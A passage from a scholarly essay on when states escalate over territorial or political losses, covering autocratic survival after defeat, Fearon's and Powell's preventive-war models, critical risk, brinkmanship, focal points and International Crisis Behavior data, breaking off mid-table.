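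Saddam nevertheless stayed in power for another 12 years. The Cato Institute's *Why Putin May Endure* uses this case to argue that autocrats often survive military disaster, and adds that Gamal Abdel Nasser ruled Egypt until he died, three years after Israel defeated it in 1967. Both cases fit Goemans's finding if Iraq and Egypt count as dictatorships whose rulers could crush their opponents. Argentina in 1982 is harder to reconcile with it. The junta was also a dictatorship, and the loss of the Falklands was moderate, but General Galtieri lost power and later went to prison for his conduct of the war.

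The type of government may therefore be too rough a guide to how much danger a leader faces. Croco and Weeks (2016), in *War outcomes and leader tenure*, describe continuing disagreement over whether defeat is more dangerous for democratic or autocratic leaders. They argue that earlier research neglected whether people blame the leader for entering the war and whether institutions make the leader easy to remove. Prorok (2013) similarly argues that in civil wars, leaders whom the public holds responsible have more reason to prolong a losing fight. Blame could explain Galtieri's fall, since he had ordered the invasion, but Nasser was also widely blamed for the crisis of 1967 and stayed in power.

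Haun's statistics support the argument about rulers less than his account of Saddam does. He recorded whether a weak state had domestic opponents capable of revolt and found no reliable effect on whether great powers achieved their aims. He suggests that this is because the information on domestic politics was too uneven across his cases. A dangerous opposition may also push a ruler to concede, as he believes happened when Muammar Gaddafi gave up supporting terrorism after Islamist militants organised inside Libya.

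If rulers do fight for their own survival, a limited setback for the state can have the same effect as an invasion. A leader who expects a coup after losing an island would escalate, while a secure leader would accept the loss. This argument resembles the one about audience costs, but here escalation depends on how much danger the leader is already in, so the same public threat over the same island should have very different results under different rulers. National anger alone should affect secure leaders as well.

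### Defining a core interest

The view risks becoming circular. A historian can infer whether a state had a core interest at stake from whether it fought, and then no case could count against the theory. Haun's treatment of Iraq runs this risk. He judged that the demand to leave Kuwait did not threaten Iraq's survival but that the 48-hour ultimatum did, and he made both judgements knowing which one Saddam had refused. There are good reasons for the distinction, but he might not have drawn it if Saddam had complied.

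Leaders have reason to call almost any issue existential, because a state that persuades its rival of this will look willing to run greater risks. After Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956, Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, said that Nasser could not be allowed to have his thumb "on our windpipe". Britain invaded, withdrew under American financial pressure within weeks, and survived without the canal. Rivals learn to discount such language, so a state with a genuine core interest at stake struggles to be believed. Nuclear doctrines that reserve nuclear weapons for threats to a state's existence raise the same problem.

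Defenders of the view can reply that researchers need not rely on what leaders say or do in the crisis. Haun's coding partly avoids this, since he started from the level of the great power's demand: a change of policy, territory outside the homeland, homeland territory or a change of regime. The great power makes its demand before the target answers, so a researcher can classify the demand without knowing the answer. Several people could also classify the demands separately, without being told how each crisis ended.

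A government's peacetime behaviour also indicates its core interests. States garrison and fortify the places they value most, settle citizens there and sign treaties to protect those places. Private planning papers are better evidence than speeches because officials do not write them to impress a rival. To assess the danger a ruler faces, researchers can look at how many recent predecessors ended in prison or exile, and whether the army has attempted a coup.

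These measures make the theory testable, and it fails some important tests. In 1947 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff advised that the United States had little strategic interest in keeping troops and bases in Korea, and most American forces had left by the middle of 1949. Yet the United States went to war there in June 1950. Britain discussed the sovereignty of the Falklands with Argentina for years, considered handing the islands over and leasing them back, and planned to withdraw its only naval patrol ship in the area. It then sent a fleet 8,000 miles to recover them. In both cases, peacetime evidence suggested that a great power would accept the loss.

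A defender of this view could answer that the attack changed what was at stake because it raised doubts about what the attacker, or others, would do next. That may be true, but the explanation then depends on the expected consequences of losing the territory rather than on the territory's value. Poland's refusal of German demands in 1939 raises the same issue. Hitler wanted Danzig, a free city under the League of Nations, and a road and railway across Polish territory. Haun did not count these demands as a threat to Poland's survival. The Polish government chose to fight after watching Germany take the Sudetenland in October 1938 and occupy Prague the following March.

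## The view that what matters is where a loss leads

On this view, a government may fight over a small loss if it will make its rival stronger, but accept a large one if it settles the dispute. Poland's refusal of German demands in 1939 and the change in British policy that year both fit this pattern. Britain had accepted Germany's annexation of Austria and the Sudetenland while its officials could still hope that Hitler's aims were limited. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) quotes the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, who wrote to the prime minister a few days before the war that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, Halifax could see no way of accommodating him.

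On this view, a loss does harm by changing what rivals are able to do, and a reputation for toughness cannot fully make up for that. Schelling's argument about reputation also concerns consequences, but in his account the harm comes from how a concession changes rivals' beliefs about a state's resolve.

Israel's treatment of two territories it captured in 1967 illustrates the difference between the size of a loss and its consequences. By 1982 it had returned the Sinai Peninsula, which is larger than Israel, under a peace treaty that limited the forces Egypt could keep there. It has kept most of the much smaller Golan Heights, which overlook northern Israel. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), cites the Golan as an example of territory whose transfer could greatly strengthen one side in later bargaining.

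### The condition for preventive war

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon used a model to work out when such an attack is rational. In the model, two states divide a good worth 1 in every period. Each period, the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole good from then on. The rising state would win with probability p1 in the first period and with a higher probability, p2, in every later period. War inflicts a one-time loss of c on the declining state, and both states value a benefit in the next period at a fraction δ of the same benefit now.

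From the second period on, the rising state demands the most that its rival will give up without fighting, which is a share of p2 + c(1 − δ). The first term is its chance of winning. The second is the cost that its rival saves by avoiding war, spread over all later periods. In the first period, the best the rising state can do for its rival is to demand nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most this much to the declining state:

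1 + δ[1 − p2 − c(1 − δ)] / (1 − δ)

Attacking at once is worth:

(1 − p1) / (1 − δ) − c

The attack is worth more when:

δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

The cost of war, c, matters less here than one might expect, because a declining state that avoids it by waiting must later accept terms that are worse by the same amount. Attacking now therefore costs the state only c − δc, or (1 − δ)c, more than waiting. This is the source of one of the two factors of (1 − δ). The other converts a one-time sum into an amount per period.

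Suppose δ is 0.9, so having the whole good for ever is worth 10. The rising state's chance of winning is now 50 per cent, and war would cost the declining state 1, so attacking now is worth 4 to the declining state. If the rising state's chance will rise only to 55 per cent, peace is worth up to 4.15 and the declining state accepts it. If the chance will rise to 80 per cent, peace is worth at most 1.9 and the declining state attacks. The declining state switches from accepting peace to attacking when the future chance is about 57 per cent, and tripling the cost of war would raise that threshold only to about 59 per cent.

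In the second case the declining state attacks before it has lost anything, even if its rival lets it keep the whole good for the first period. If the balance of power stayed at 50 per cent, the same state would accept the permanent loss of up to 60 per cent of the good, because the remaining 40 per cent would be worth as much to it as a war.

### Why promises of restraint fail

If war would also reduce the rising state's payoff by 1, each state would expect 4 from fighting in the first period but 5 from a permanent even split. The rising state would promise such a split to avoid being attacked. From the second period, however, it could demand 90 per cent of the good, and its rival would do no better by fighting than by agreeing. No court or government could enforce the earlier promise, which creates what scholars call a commitment problem. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems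 and Preventive War* explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know that the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

The problem can arise even when neither state is unusually greedy or misreads the other. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily an invasion. He gives the 1991 Gulf War as an example. An Iraq that had taken both Kuwait and Saudi Arabia would not have invaded the United States, but it could have used its control of oil to put pressure on Washington. If he is right, the United States fought to prevent an outcome that would have threatened neither its survival nor its territory.

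A rising state can sometimes escape the problem by giving up part of what makes it stronger. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, for example, a European power that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make gains as compensation.

Powell generalised Fearon's result. He asked how much a rising state could credibly promise, given that it will never settle for less than it could get by fighting. War follows if what the rising state could expect from fighting grows by more than the bargaining surplus from one period to the next. The surplus is the value of the whole good minus what the two states together could expect from fighting now. In the example, the good is worth 10 and each side expects 4 from war, so the surplus is 2.

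Powell's condition is harder to meet than Fearon's, because in Fearon's model the rising state takes everything it can once it is strong. The table shows what peace is worth to the declining state under each assumption. Attacking is worth 4 in every row.

| Rival's later chance of winning | Rival takes all it can | Rival takes only what war would give it |
|---|---|---|
| 55 per cent | 4.15 | 5.95 |
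| 70 per cent | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 80 per cent | 1.9 | 3.7 |

At 70 per cent, whether the declining state attacks depends on which side will be able to set the terms later, but at 80 per cent it attacks either way.

Powell also considered wars that permanently destroy a fraction d of the good. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d). A war that destroyed a fifth of the good would be worth fighting only to prevent a rise of more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half of the good, no shift would be large enough. This helps to explain why nuclear powers have let each other grow stronger.

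The same reasoning applies when the disputed object is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon writes that one of the main reasons was that the Finns feared that Stalin might use the islands to press for more. Haun classed this as a demand for home territory, but on Fearon's reading the islands mattered because of what Stalin could do with them.

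Concessions of this kind need not lead to war. Fearon later showed that if each small transfer of land changes the balance of power only slightly, the losing side may keep giving way, because at every step fighting is no better than yielding again. This is one reason salami tactics, a series of small gains each too minor to draw major retaliation, can work. War becomes a danger when the next transfer includes a mountain pass or a river crossing that suddenly makes the taker much stronger. Powell calculates that if war would do lasting damage, this jump in power has to be fairly large to cause one.

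### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the American political scientist Dale Copeland argued that the state most likely to start a great-power war is a dominant one that is still strong but expects to decline steeply and cannot see how to prevent it. Other scholars had argued that dominant states start such wars, or that rising ones do. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Copeland added expectations about trade. A state that depends on imports has good reason to keep the peace while it expects to receive them, but much less once it expects a rival to cut them off.

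Japan is his best-known example. In July 1941 Japanese forces moved into southern Indochina, and on 26 July the United States froze Japan's assets, which effectively ended its purchases of American oil. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, Japan predicted that its fuel oil would run out in two years. Washington would restore supplies only if Japan left its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdrew from China and Indochina. Japan had lost no territory, and its forces were still advancing. But its navy would soon be unable to fight, and the United States had begun a huge warship-building programme the year before.

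McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, debated the second book with Copeland. Copeland replied that Japan's leaders knew their economy might eventually recover from the loss of oil, but by then the United States and the Soviet Union would have overtaken Japan in regional military power. Japan tried three rounds of diplomacy and moved definitively towards war only in late November, when it was clear that President Roosevelt would not relax the sanctions.

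Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Japan's economy grew from 15 per cent of the size of the American economy in 1929 to 23 per cent in 1940. In Fearon's model, such a rising state should wait. Monteiro and Debs argue that the commitment problem lay with the United States, which controlled resources Japan needed to grow and could not credibly promise not to exploit that control. Japan was unlikely to win a war, but victory would have freed it to grow, while peace would have held it back.

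The two explanations are closer than they look, because in both Japan's leaders were reacting to what they expected to happen. The growth figures cover the years before the embargo, and Monteiro and Debs agree that the embargo left Japan to choose between war and relative decline.

The timing is a bigger problem for both. Monteiro and Debs quote the prime minister, Konoye Fumimaro, saying that the possibility of war with Britain and America would not deter Japan from advancing into Southeast Asia. The imperial conference approved that advance on 2 July, more than three weeks before the embargo. Japan could also have regained its oil by giving up conquests outside its homeland. In the roundtable, Benjamin Fordham notes that political assassinations had helped produce leaders who valued Japan's great-power status so highly that they would start a war many of them expected to lose. The embargo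 explains well why Japan attacked in December 1941, but it is less useful for explaining why Japan would not leave China, where pride and ambition probably mattered more.

### Why most shifts in power pass without war

Copeland's larger body of evidence, drawn from 40 periods between 1790 and 1991, has a serious gap. By Fordham's account, Copeland found support for his trade theory in 86.7 per cent of the cases, but Fordham objects that every period either was a crisis or war or led up to one. The sample omits relations between Britain and the United States after their 1895–96 dispute over Venezuela's border, when the United States was overtaking Britain and the two did not fight. The success rate therefore does not measure how often decline leads to war. *A World Safe for Commerce*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of Copeland's 2024 book of the same name, describes a broader theory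 that also covers how great powers avoid conflict, applied to 250 years of American foreign policy.

Other cases also ended peacefully. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own. Forty years later the declining Soviet Union still had an enormous army, but let its allies in Eastern Europe go. Nuclear weapons probably explain part of this restraint, since they made a great-power war far more destructive. Soviet leaders also hoped for better relations with the West, so they may not have expected the loss to lead to anything worse.

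Even Fearon does not claim that fear of decline often causes wars by itself. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not have credibly promised to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. Yet the Germans seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon concludes that this fear made them much more willing to risk war but probably did not cause the war alone. He cites Jack Levy's judgement that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause war.

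Whether a declining state goes to war may depend on its military options. In *Power Shifts, Strategy, and War*, Dong Sun Lee examined 14 shifts in power among great powers over two centuries. He argues that the risk of war depends mainly on whether the declining state has a manoeuvre strategy, which seeks a quick victory by throwing the enemy off balance, or an attrition strategy, which wears the enemy down. Germany had the Schlieffen Plan to defeat France rapidly in 1914, and Japan had its plan to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941. In Fearon's terms, a state that expects a quick victory is more optimistic about winning now and expects to lose less in the fighting.

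### Hidden weapons programmes

Economic growth seldom changes the balance of power fast enough to meet Fearon's condition. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises an article in which he and Alexandre Debs argue that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments. A state can change its relative power much faster by building nuclear weapons than by building factories, and some writers extend the argument to advanced AI projects.

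Unlike economic growth, a weapons programme is something a state can decide not to start. Suppose that a state would lose 10 from a preventive war and 50 from a rival's new weapon. If it could observe everything its rival did, it could credibly threaten to attack as soon as work began. The rival would then not build the weapon, and there would be no war. If the state cannot observe its rival clearly, the rival may be tempted to build in secret, and the state has to act on suspicion. It does better to attack whenever it thinks the chance that a programme exists is above 20 per cent, so it may attack a rival that has no programme.

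Debs and Monteiro explain the 2003 American invasion of Iraq this way. Washington expected to lose far less by fighting Iraq than by having to deter a nuclear-armed Saddam Hussein. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration trusted its intelligence agencies less and worried that Iraq might pass a nuclear weapon to terrorists. In the example, if the state stood to lose 200 from the weapon instead of 50, a 5 per cent chance of a programme would be enough to justify an attack. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 but could not settle the question, and it became clear only after the invasion that Iraq had no such weapons.

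North Korea did have a nuclear weapons programme, but the United States did not attack it. Debs and Monteiro give two reasons. North Korea could have inflicted heavy losses on the United States and its allies with conventional weapons, so a war would have done them much more harm. That threat also meant Washington already had few options against North Korea, so a North Korean bomb would take away fewer of them.

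The political scientist David Lake, replying on the blog Duck of Minerva, called the article an important addition to the theory. He thought its key innovation was the delay between a military investment and its effect on the balance of power, which gives the other side time to attack. But Lake had argued earlier that self-delusion helped to cause the war, because American officials ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes and Saddam misjudged how determined they were. Debs and Monteiro answer that Saddam's strategy was risky but not irrational, since he hoped that France or Russia would block the invasion or that American casualties would turn the US public against it. They concede that their approach cannot explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would matter so much. That is a large concession, because the attacks of 11 September changed what American officials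 feared without making Iraq any stronger, and Debs and Monteiro take those fears as given in their model.

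## What signalling and escalation models say about where thresholds lie

All three views are claims about what a state expects to lose by giving way. Strategists have a formula for how much risk of war is worth accepting to avoid such a loss, which helps show where the views differ.

### Critical risk

Suppose that a state faces a demand and must either yield or stand firm. If it stands firm, either its rival backs down or war follows. Let W be the value to the state of the rival backing down, Y the value of yielding and F the value of war. If the chance of war is p, standing firm is worth (1 − p)W + pF on average. This is more than Y when:

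p < (W − Y) / (W − F)

The right-hand side is the state's critical risk, the highest chance of war it will accept rather than yield. It is high when yielding would be nearly as bad as war, and low when yielding would be nearly as good as winning.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg developed the idea of critical risk in lectures on coercion in 1959. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* illustrates it with one of Ellsberg's examples, in which a robber threatens a bank teller with acid. The teller should hand over the money if the chance that the threat is real exceeds the critical risk. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg 1960) used the term for the chance of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between waiting and striking first. Ellsberg warned that his framework could not provide answers and was at most "a machine for asking useful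 questions".

The table applies the formula to a state for which W is 100 and F is −100.

| What the state expects if it yields | Y | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| A small loss and nothing more | 90 | 5% |
| The same loss, plus a reputation cost of 20 | 70 | 15% |
| The same loss, with an even chance that it leads to one worth −80 | 5 | 47.5% |
| The same loss, plus the ruler's fall, which costs the ruler 100 | −10 | 55% |
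| The loss of a core interest | −80 | 90% |

People who think states escalate only over core interests and regime survival would put most limited setbacks in the first or second row. A reputational loss of 20 triples the critical risk, but the state will still yield if it thinks the chance of war is one in five. People who think limited setbacks provoke escalation need reputation, status and public anger to lower Y by much more than 20. For people who judge a setback by what it could lead to, the important number is the chance of a worse loss later.

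That chance is hard to estimate. *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell 1996) treats British policy in the 1930s as a decision by a declining state that did not know how much its rival wanted. Concessions were better than war if Germany's aims were limited, but if they were unlimited, Britain would have to fight and do better to fight early, while it was relatively stronger. But a state that stands firm early may fight a rival that would soon have been satisfied.

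The ruler's row assumes that war would be no worse for the ruler than for the country. If war would also bring the ruler down, F falls by 100 as well, and the critical risk drops to about 37 per cent.

A state's choice also depends on how likely it thinks war is. A government with a critical risk of only 5 per cent will stand firm over a trivial loss if it puts the chance of war at 2 per cent. Argentina's junta invaded the Falklands expecting Britain to negotiate, so the invasion says little about how much risk the junta would knowingly have run. Choosing between the three views therefore depends on several questions of fact:

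- After a state yields, how much more do its rival and other states demand of it?
- Do leaders who accept a limited loss fall from power more often than leaders who fight over one?
- Does the thing lost make the rival stronger in the next dispute, and does the loser know this at the time?
- Do states respond more forcefully when they have more at stake?
- When a state escalates over a small loss, how likely do its leaders think war is?

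### Why a rival cannot simply ask

A challenger that knew a state's critical risk would know how far it could push. It cannot find out by asking, because a state with little at stake would give the same answer as one with a core interest at stake: both want the challenger to think they would accept a 90 per cent chance of war. Fearon considers private information, combined with reasons to misrepresent it, to be one of the two main explanations for why rational states fight, the other being the commitment problem.

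More skilful diplomacy cannot always solve this. Fey and Ramsay prove in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* that, under fairly weak conditions, no bargaining procedure can rule out a costly war if both states are free to reject an agreement. Uncertainty about the other side's costs of war does relatively little harm, but uncertainty about its strength is more dangerous because that strength also determines how well one's own side would do.

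A rival will believe a signal only if a bluffing state would not want to send it. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968) lists four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it will lose if it does not act, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Fearon (1997) divides costly signals into two kinds. A state sinks costs when it spends something it cannot recover, for example by building a base near the disputed territory. It ties its hands when it creates a penalty it will suffer only if it backs down, for example when its leader makes a public threat and so risks audience costs.

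Sinking costs does not change a state's critical risk, because spending 15 lowers W, Y and F by 15 each and leaves the differences between them the same. The spending works only by revealing how much the state has at stake. In the table's first row, the state gains just 10 by prevailing instead of yielding, so it would not spend 15 to make its rival back down. A state with a core interest at stake gains 180, so it would.

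Tying hands lowers only Y. A penalty of 15 for backing down raises the critical risk over the small loss from 5 to 12.5 per cent, even if the leader was bluffing when making the threat. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. Mobilising an army costs money whatever happens, but it also improves the state's prospects in a war, which raises F and so the critical risk. States can therefore move their own thresholds during a crisis, so even an accurate peacetime estimate may soon be out of date.

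Plain statements are sometimes credible. In Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, a threatened state can back down, resist, mobilise, or work to drain the resources of the state that threatened it. Even a purely verbal threat is therefore risky for the state that makes it. In 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia fought Austria. Bismarck replied that Germany could not allow Austria to be destroyed as a great power. The answer was believable because it put Germany's friendship with Russia at risk, and Russia came to terms with Austria instead. The same kind of risk gives determined states a reason to stay silent, and Trager shows that war can follow even when a clear statement would have prevented it.

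### Brinkmanship

When both sides have nuclear weapons, F is so low that the formula seems to rule out almost all threats. If F is −10,000 instead of −100, the critical risk is about 1.8 per cent for a state that would lose a core interest and about 0.1 per cent for a state facing the small loss. Neither state would start a nuclear war on purpose, but either might accept a slight chance of one.

In Schelling's theory of nuclear crises, a state can threaten its rival by doing something that might cause a nuclear war by accident, such as fighting a limited war, rather than by threatening to start one deliberately. The rival must then decide whether to go on sharing the danger. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance" and compared it to rocking a boat with two people in it. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges around a Soviet submarine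 without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its commander reportedly took the explosions for an attack and ordered his crew to ready the torpedo.

*Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell 1988) models a crisis as a game in which each state is unsure of the other's resolve. Suppose that the first step carries a 4 per cent chance of disaster, the second 8 per cent, the third 12 per cent and the fourth 16 per cent. A state with a critical risk of 15 per cent might take the third step if it were sure that its rival would then yield, but it would never take the fourth. No single event marks its threshold, and its rival cannot see how close the state is to it. By the time the two states have taken three steps between them, the chance that disaster has struck is about 22 per cent. The state would not have accepted that risk all at once, but it can reach it in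 stages because at each step it weighs only the danger still to come.

The more determined side does not necessarily win. Powell found that a state can be less likely to prevail when its resolve is greater, and that reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable. He also found that crises are less likely when the conflict of interest is severe. A count of past crises may therefore include few over core interests simply because states avoided starting such crises.

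Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, reject the idea that a crisis is a competition in taking risks. They object that its supporters never specified how leaders would lose control of events, and that American and Soviet leaders were extremely cautious in the worst crises of the Cold War. The submarine incident partly answers the first objection. The second is weaker than it looks, because leaders who believed the danger was real would be cautious. American leaders also accepted some risk in 1962, when they put nuclear forces on high alert partly to signal to Moscow. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, model the Cuban missile crisis as a game of chicken that unfolds over time, in which both sides practise brinkmanship.

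### Focal points

Some thresholds are sharp lines rather than points along a gradual rise in risk. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone they could not contact. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station because they expected the other person to choose it too. He called such an answer a focal point, one that stands out enough for people to settle on it without discussion.

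Enemies can limit a war in the same way. They need a line that both can identify and each expects the other to notice, such as a river, a border, or the difference between using nuclear weapons and not using them. "No nuclear weapons" works as a limit because it leaves no number to dispute, whereas a limit of five small weapons would raise the question of why not six. Schelling also suggests tentatively, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff*, that the edge of the homeland separates threats that are credible even if unspoken from threats that a state has to make credible.

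When a state crosses a focal line, such as a recognised border, its rival learns that the old limit no longer holds and may not know where the next one is. A short advance across such a border can therefore cause more alarm than a longer advance through disputed land, even if the territory taken is worth very little. This fits the view that states respond to what a loss leads to.

### How a conflict stays limited

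Kilgour and Zagare use a model with one such line to ask when fighting will stop short of it. A challenger can accept the status quo or demand a change. The defender can concede, respond in kind or escalate across the line. If the defender responds in kind, the challenger can stop there, and the conflict stays limited. If the challenger escalates instead, the defender must give way or escalate too, and escalating leads to all-out conflict. Both sides prefer the status quo to limited conflict, and limited conflict to all-out conflict.

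In this model, a limited conflict never happens if each side knows the other's preferences, because either the challenger makes no demand or the defender concedes at once. A limited conflict is most likely when the challenger is unsure whether the defender would respond in kind, makes its demand hoping for a concession, and meets unexpected resistance. The challenger must then conclude that a defender willing to resist is probably also willing to escalate.

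In their numerical example, the challenger values the status quo at 60, a concession at 100 and a limited conflict at 40. If the defender concedes whenever it is unwilling to respond in kind, the challenger gains by making its demand as long as it thinks the chance of resistance is below two-thirds. If the defender resists, escalating would bring the challenger 45 if the defender then gave way, but 25 or less if the defender escalated in turn. The challenger's critical risk, the highest chance of counter-escalation it would accept, is therefore at most (45 − 40)/(45 − 25), or 25 per cent. If it thinks the chance is higher than that, the conflict stays limited.

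A limited conflict cannot occur if the defender has prepared only for massive retaliation, because the defender can then only concede or escalate. Limited conflict is also unlikely if everyone knows that the defender will respond in kind. Resistance that the challenger fully expected is little evidence that the defender would go further.

Kilgour and Zagare see this pattern at Fashoda in 1898, in the Berlin blockade of 1948 and in the Cuban missile crisis. They also apply it to Korea, where United Nations forces crossed the 38th parallel because their commanders thought Chinese intervention unlikely. When China did intervene, Washington scaled back its aims and tried to limit the war. American officials had failed to recognise the point at which China would enter the war, but the Chinese border was a clear limit, and President Truman refused to carry the war across it. These cases illustrate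 the model but do not test it, because the same conditions also allow other outcomes, including all-out war.

*Threading the Needle* (2025) examines when a nuclear power will accept a conventional defeat instead of escalating. It argues that the attacker must be able to win while limiting where it fights, what it hits, how large a force it uses and how long it takes. The attacker also needs nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate. In terms of critical risk, the limits keep Y tolerable for the loser by giving it less reason to fear for its regime or territory, while the attacker's ability to retaliate keeps F terrible. The article expects such victories to be rare because the restraint that prevents escalation also makes winning harder. For example, an army may have to spare the bases and command posts its enemy needs to keep fighting, because the enemy's nuclear forces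 also depend on them.

### Four types of nuclear crisis

Some crises may have a sharp threshold, and others only a rising risk. The political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald sort nuclear crises by whether either side has strong reasons to use nuclear weapons first, and by how well leaders can control escalation. A state may want to use nuclear weapons first if they might not survive an attack, or if it relies on nuclear threats to make up for a weak army. Control depends on firm command over the weapons, clear red lines, good communications, and keeping conventional fighting away from nuclear forces.

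| Type of crisis | Reasons to use nuclear weapons first | Leaders' control | What mainly decides the outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Weak | High | Conventional forces | China and India at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Strong | High | Conventional forces, and nuclear forces if the crisis nears nuclear use | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Weak | Low | Resolve | Cuba, 1962 |
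| Firestorm | Strong | Low | Nuclear forces | A possible crisis between the United States and North Korea |

At Kargil the threshold was fairly sharp. India did not let its air force cross the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, even though this restraint led to more Indian casualties. In the Cuban missile crisis, official messages took six hours to arrive and neither side knew what the other would fight over, so leaders faced a general danger of war.

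Bell and Macdonald expect states to enter the safer types of crisis over minor interests and the more dangerous types only over vital ones. If they are right, the three views may each describe different crises. Two nuclear powers could readily move troops around in a remote valley over a limited setback, but risk a firestorm only when their survival was at stake. Classifying a crisis requires judgement, though. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1962, and some of President Kennedy's advisers thought this gave it an advantage. Kennedy himself doubted it, which is partly why Bell and Macdonald class American reasons to strike first as weak.

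### When the more resolved state takes less risk

Observers often infer a state's resolve from the risks that it runs. Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, show when this inference is sound. They define resolve as how well a state expects to do in an all-out war, which it knows better than its rival does. They prove that in a "contest of nerves", where states differ in resolve but not in the burden of raising the risk, a state with more resolve runs at least as great a total risk of war as one with less, whatever form the bargaining takes. Powell finds that resolve can be a disadvantage, but he defines it more broadly, also counting what a state would get by winning or conceding the crisis.

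In one example, a defender can respond to a challenge cautiously, which keeps 40 per cent of a disputed prize if war is avoided and carries a 5 per cent risk of accidental war, or boldly, which keeps 75 per cent but raises the risk to 20 per cent. The prize is worth 1, and war is worth −1 to a resolved defender and −2 to a less resolved one. The resolved defender has a higher expected payoff from the bold response (0.40 against 0.33), and the less resolved one from the cautious response (0.28 against 0.20).

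The pattern can reverse in a contest of capabilities, in which the responses are costly measures such as blockades, airlifts or arms for a rebel group. Suppose the cautious response costs a resolved defender 0.1 and the bold one 0.4, while the same responses cost a less resolved defender 0.45 and 0.5. War is also less bad for both than before, at −0.1 for the resolved defender and −0.3 for the less resolved one. The resolved defender now chooses caution, because boldness would cost it 0.3 more. Boldness costs the less resolved defender only 0.05 more, so it chooses the bold response, which wins more. It therefore runs a 20 per cent risk of war, compared with 5 per cent for the resolved defender.

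The reversal happens when resolve increases the extra burden of the bold response by more than it reduces the fear of war. In the example, moving from caution to boldness is 0.25 more burdensome for the resolved defender than for the other, while the extra 15 points of risk are only 0.03 worse for the less resolved defender. Kenkel and Schram say real cases could go either way. A country with excellent command systems may be better at every level of war, while one like North Korea may be willing to run nuclear risks but poor at anything less drastic. A state that responds mildly to a setback may therefore be highly resolved but have a less burdensome way to respond.

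Scholars also disagree about whether using less force makes a crisis safer. In Powell's (2015) *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, using more force makes victory more likely but also raises the danger of nuclear war. A challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side. Schram's (2025) *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* instead assumes that the danger grows the longer the fighting lasts, and that wars between evenly matched armies last longest. In one numerical example, a war between equal armies has a 20 per cent chance of turning nuclear, compared with about 8 per cent for a war that one side is 90 per cent likely to win. A state that fears nuclear war may then do best to use more force and end the war quickly.

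Schram uses this to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so forcefully despite the possibility of Western intervention. But Moscow also had a core interest at stake in Hungary, which was reason enough to use overwhelming force even without fear of a long war.

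## Do higher stakes bring harsher responses? Crisis data and three earlier cases

If states weigh what they would lose by yielding against the risk of war, they should respond more forcefully when more is at stake. Records of several hundred crises support this prediction less clearly than one might expect, partly because the stakes are hard to measure and partly because some of the most dangerous disputes never become crises.

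### The International Crisis Behavior data

Much of the statistical work on crises uses data from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, which the political scientists Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld began in 1975. *Version 16*, released in 2025, covers 512 crises from 1918 to 2021. Several states may take part in one crisis, and the data describe each state's experience separately, for a total of 1,131.

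Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, count a state as being in a crisis when its top leaders perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a high probability of fighting. Coders look for evidence of these perceptions in leaders' diaries, memoirs and speeches. A state can therefore be in a crisis when its rival is not. Hewitt and Wilkenfeld (1999), in *One-Sided Crises in the International System*, studied 109 such cases and found that states behaved differently in them.

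Sweijs, Usanov and Rutten (2016), in *Back to the Brink*, counted more than 450 crises since the First World War and found that 45 per cent passed without violence. The ICB coders sort the rest into minor clashes, serious clashes and full-scale war.

The coders also record the gravest threat that each state's leaders perceived. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) reduces the categories to two, treating a state's stakes as high if it faced grave damage or a threat to its existence, and as low otherwise.

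| Threat | Example from the codebook | Closest kind of loss | Stakes in Beardsley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Mauritania and Senegal, 1989–91 | Limited setback | Low |
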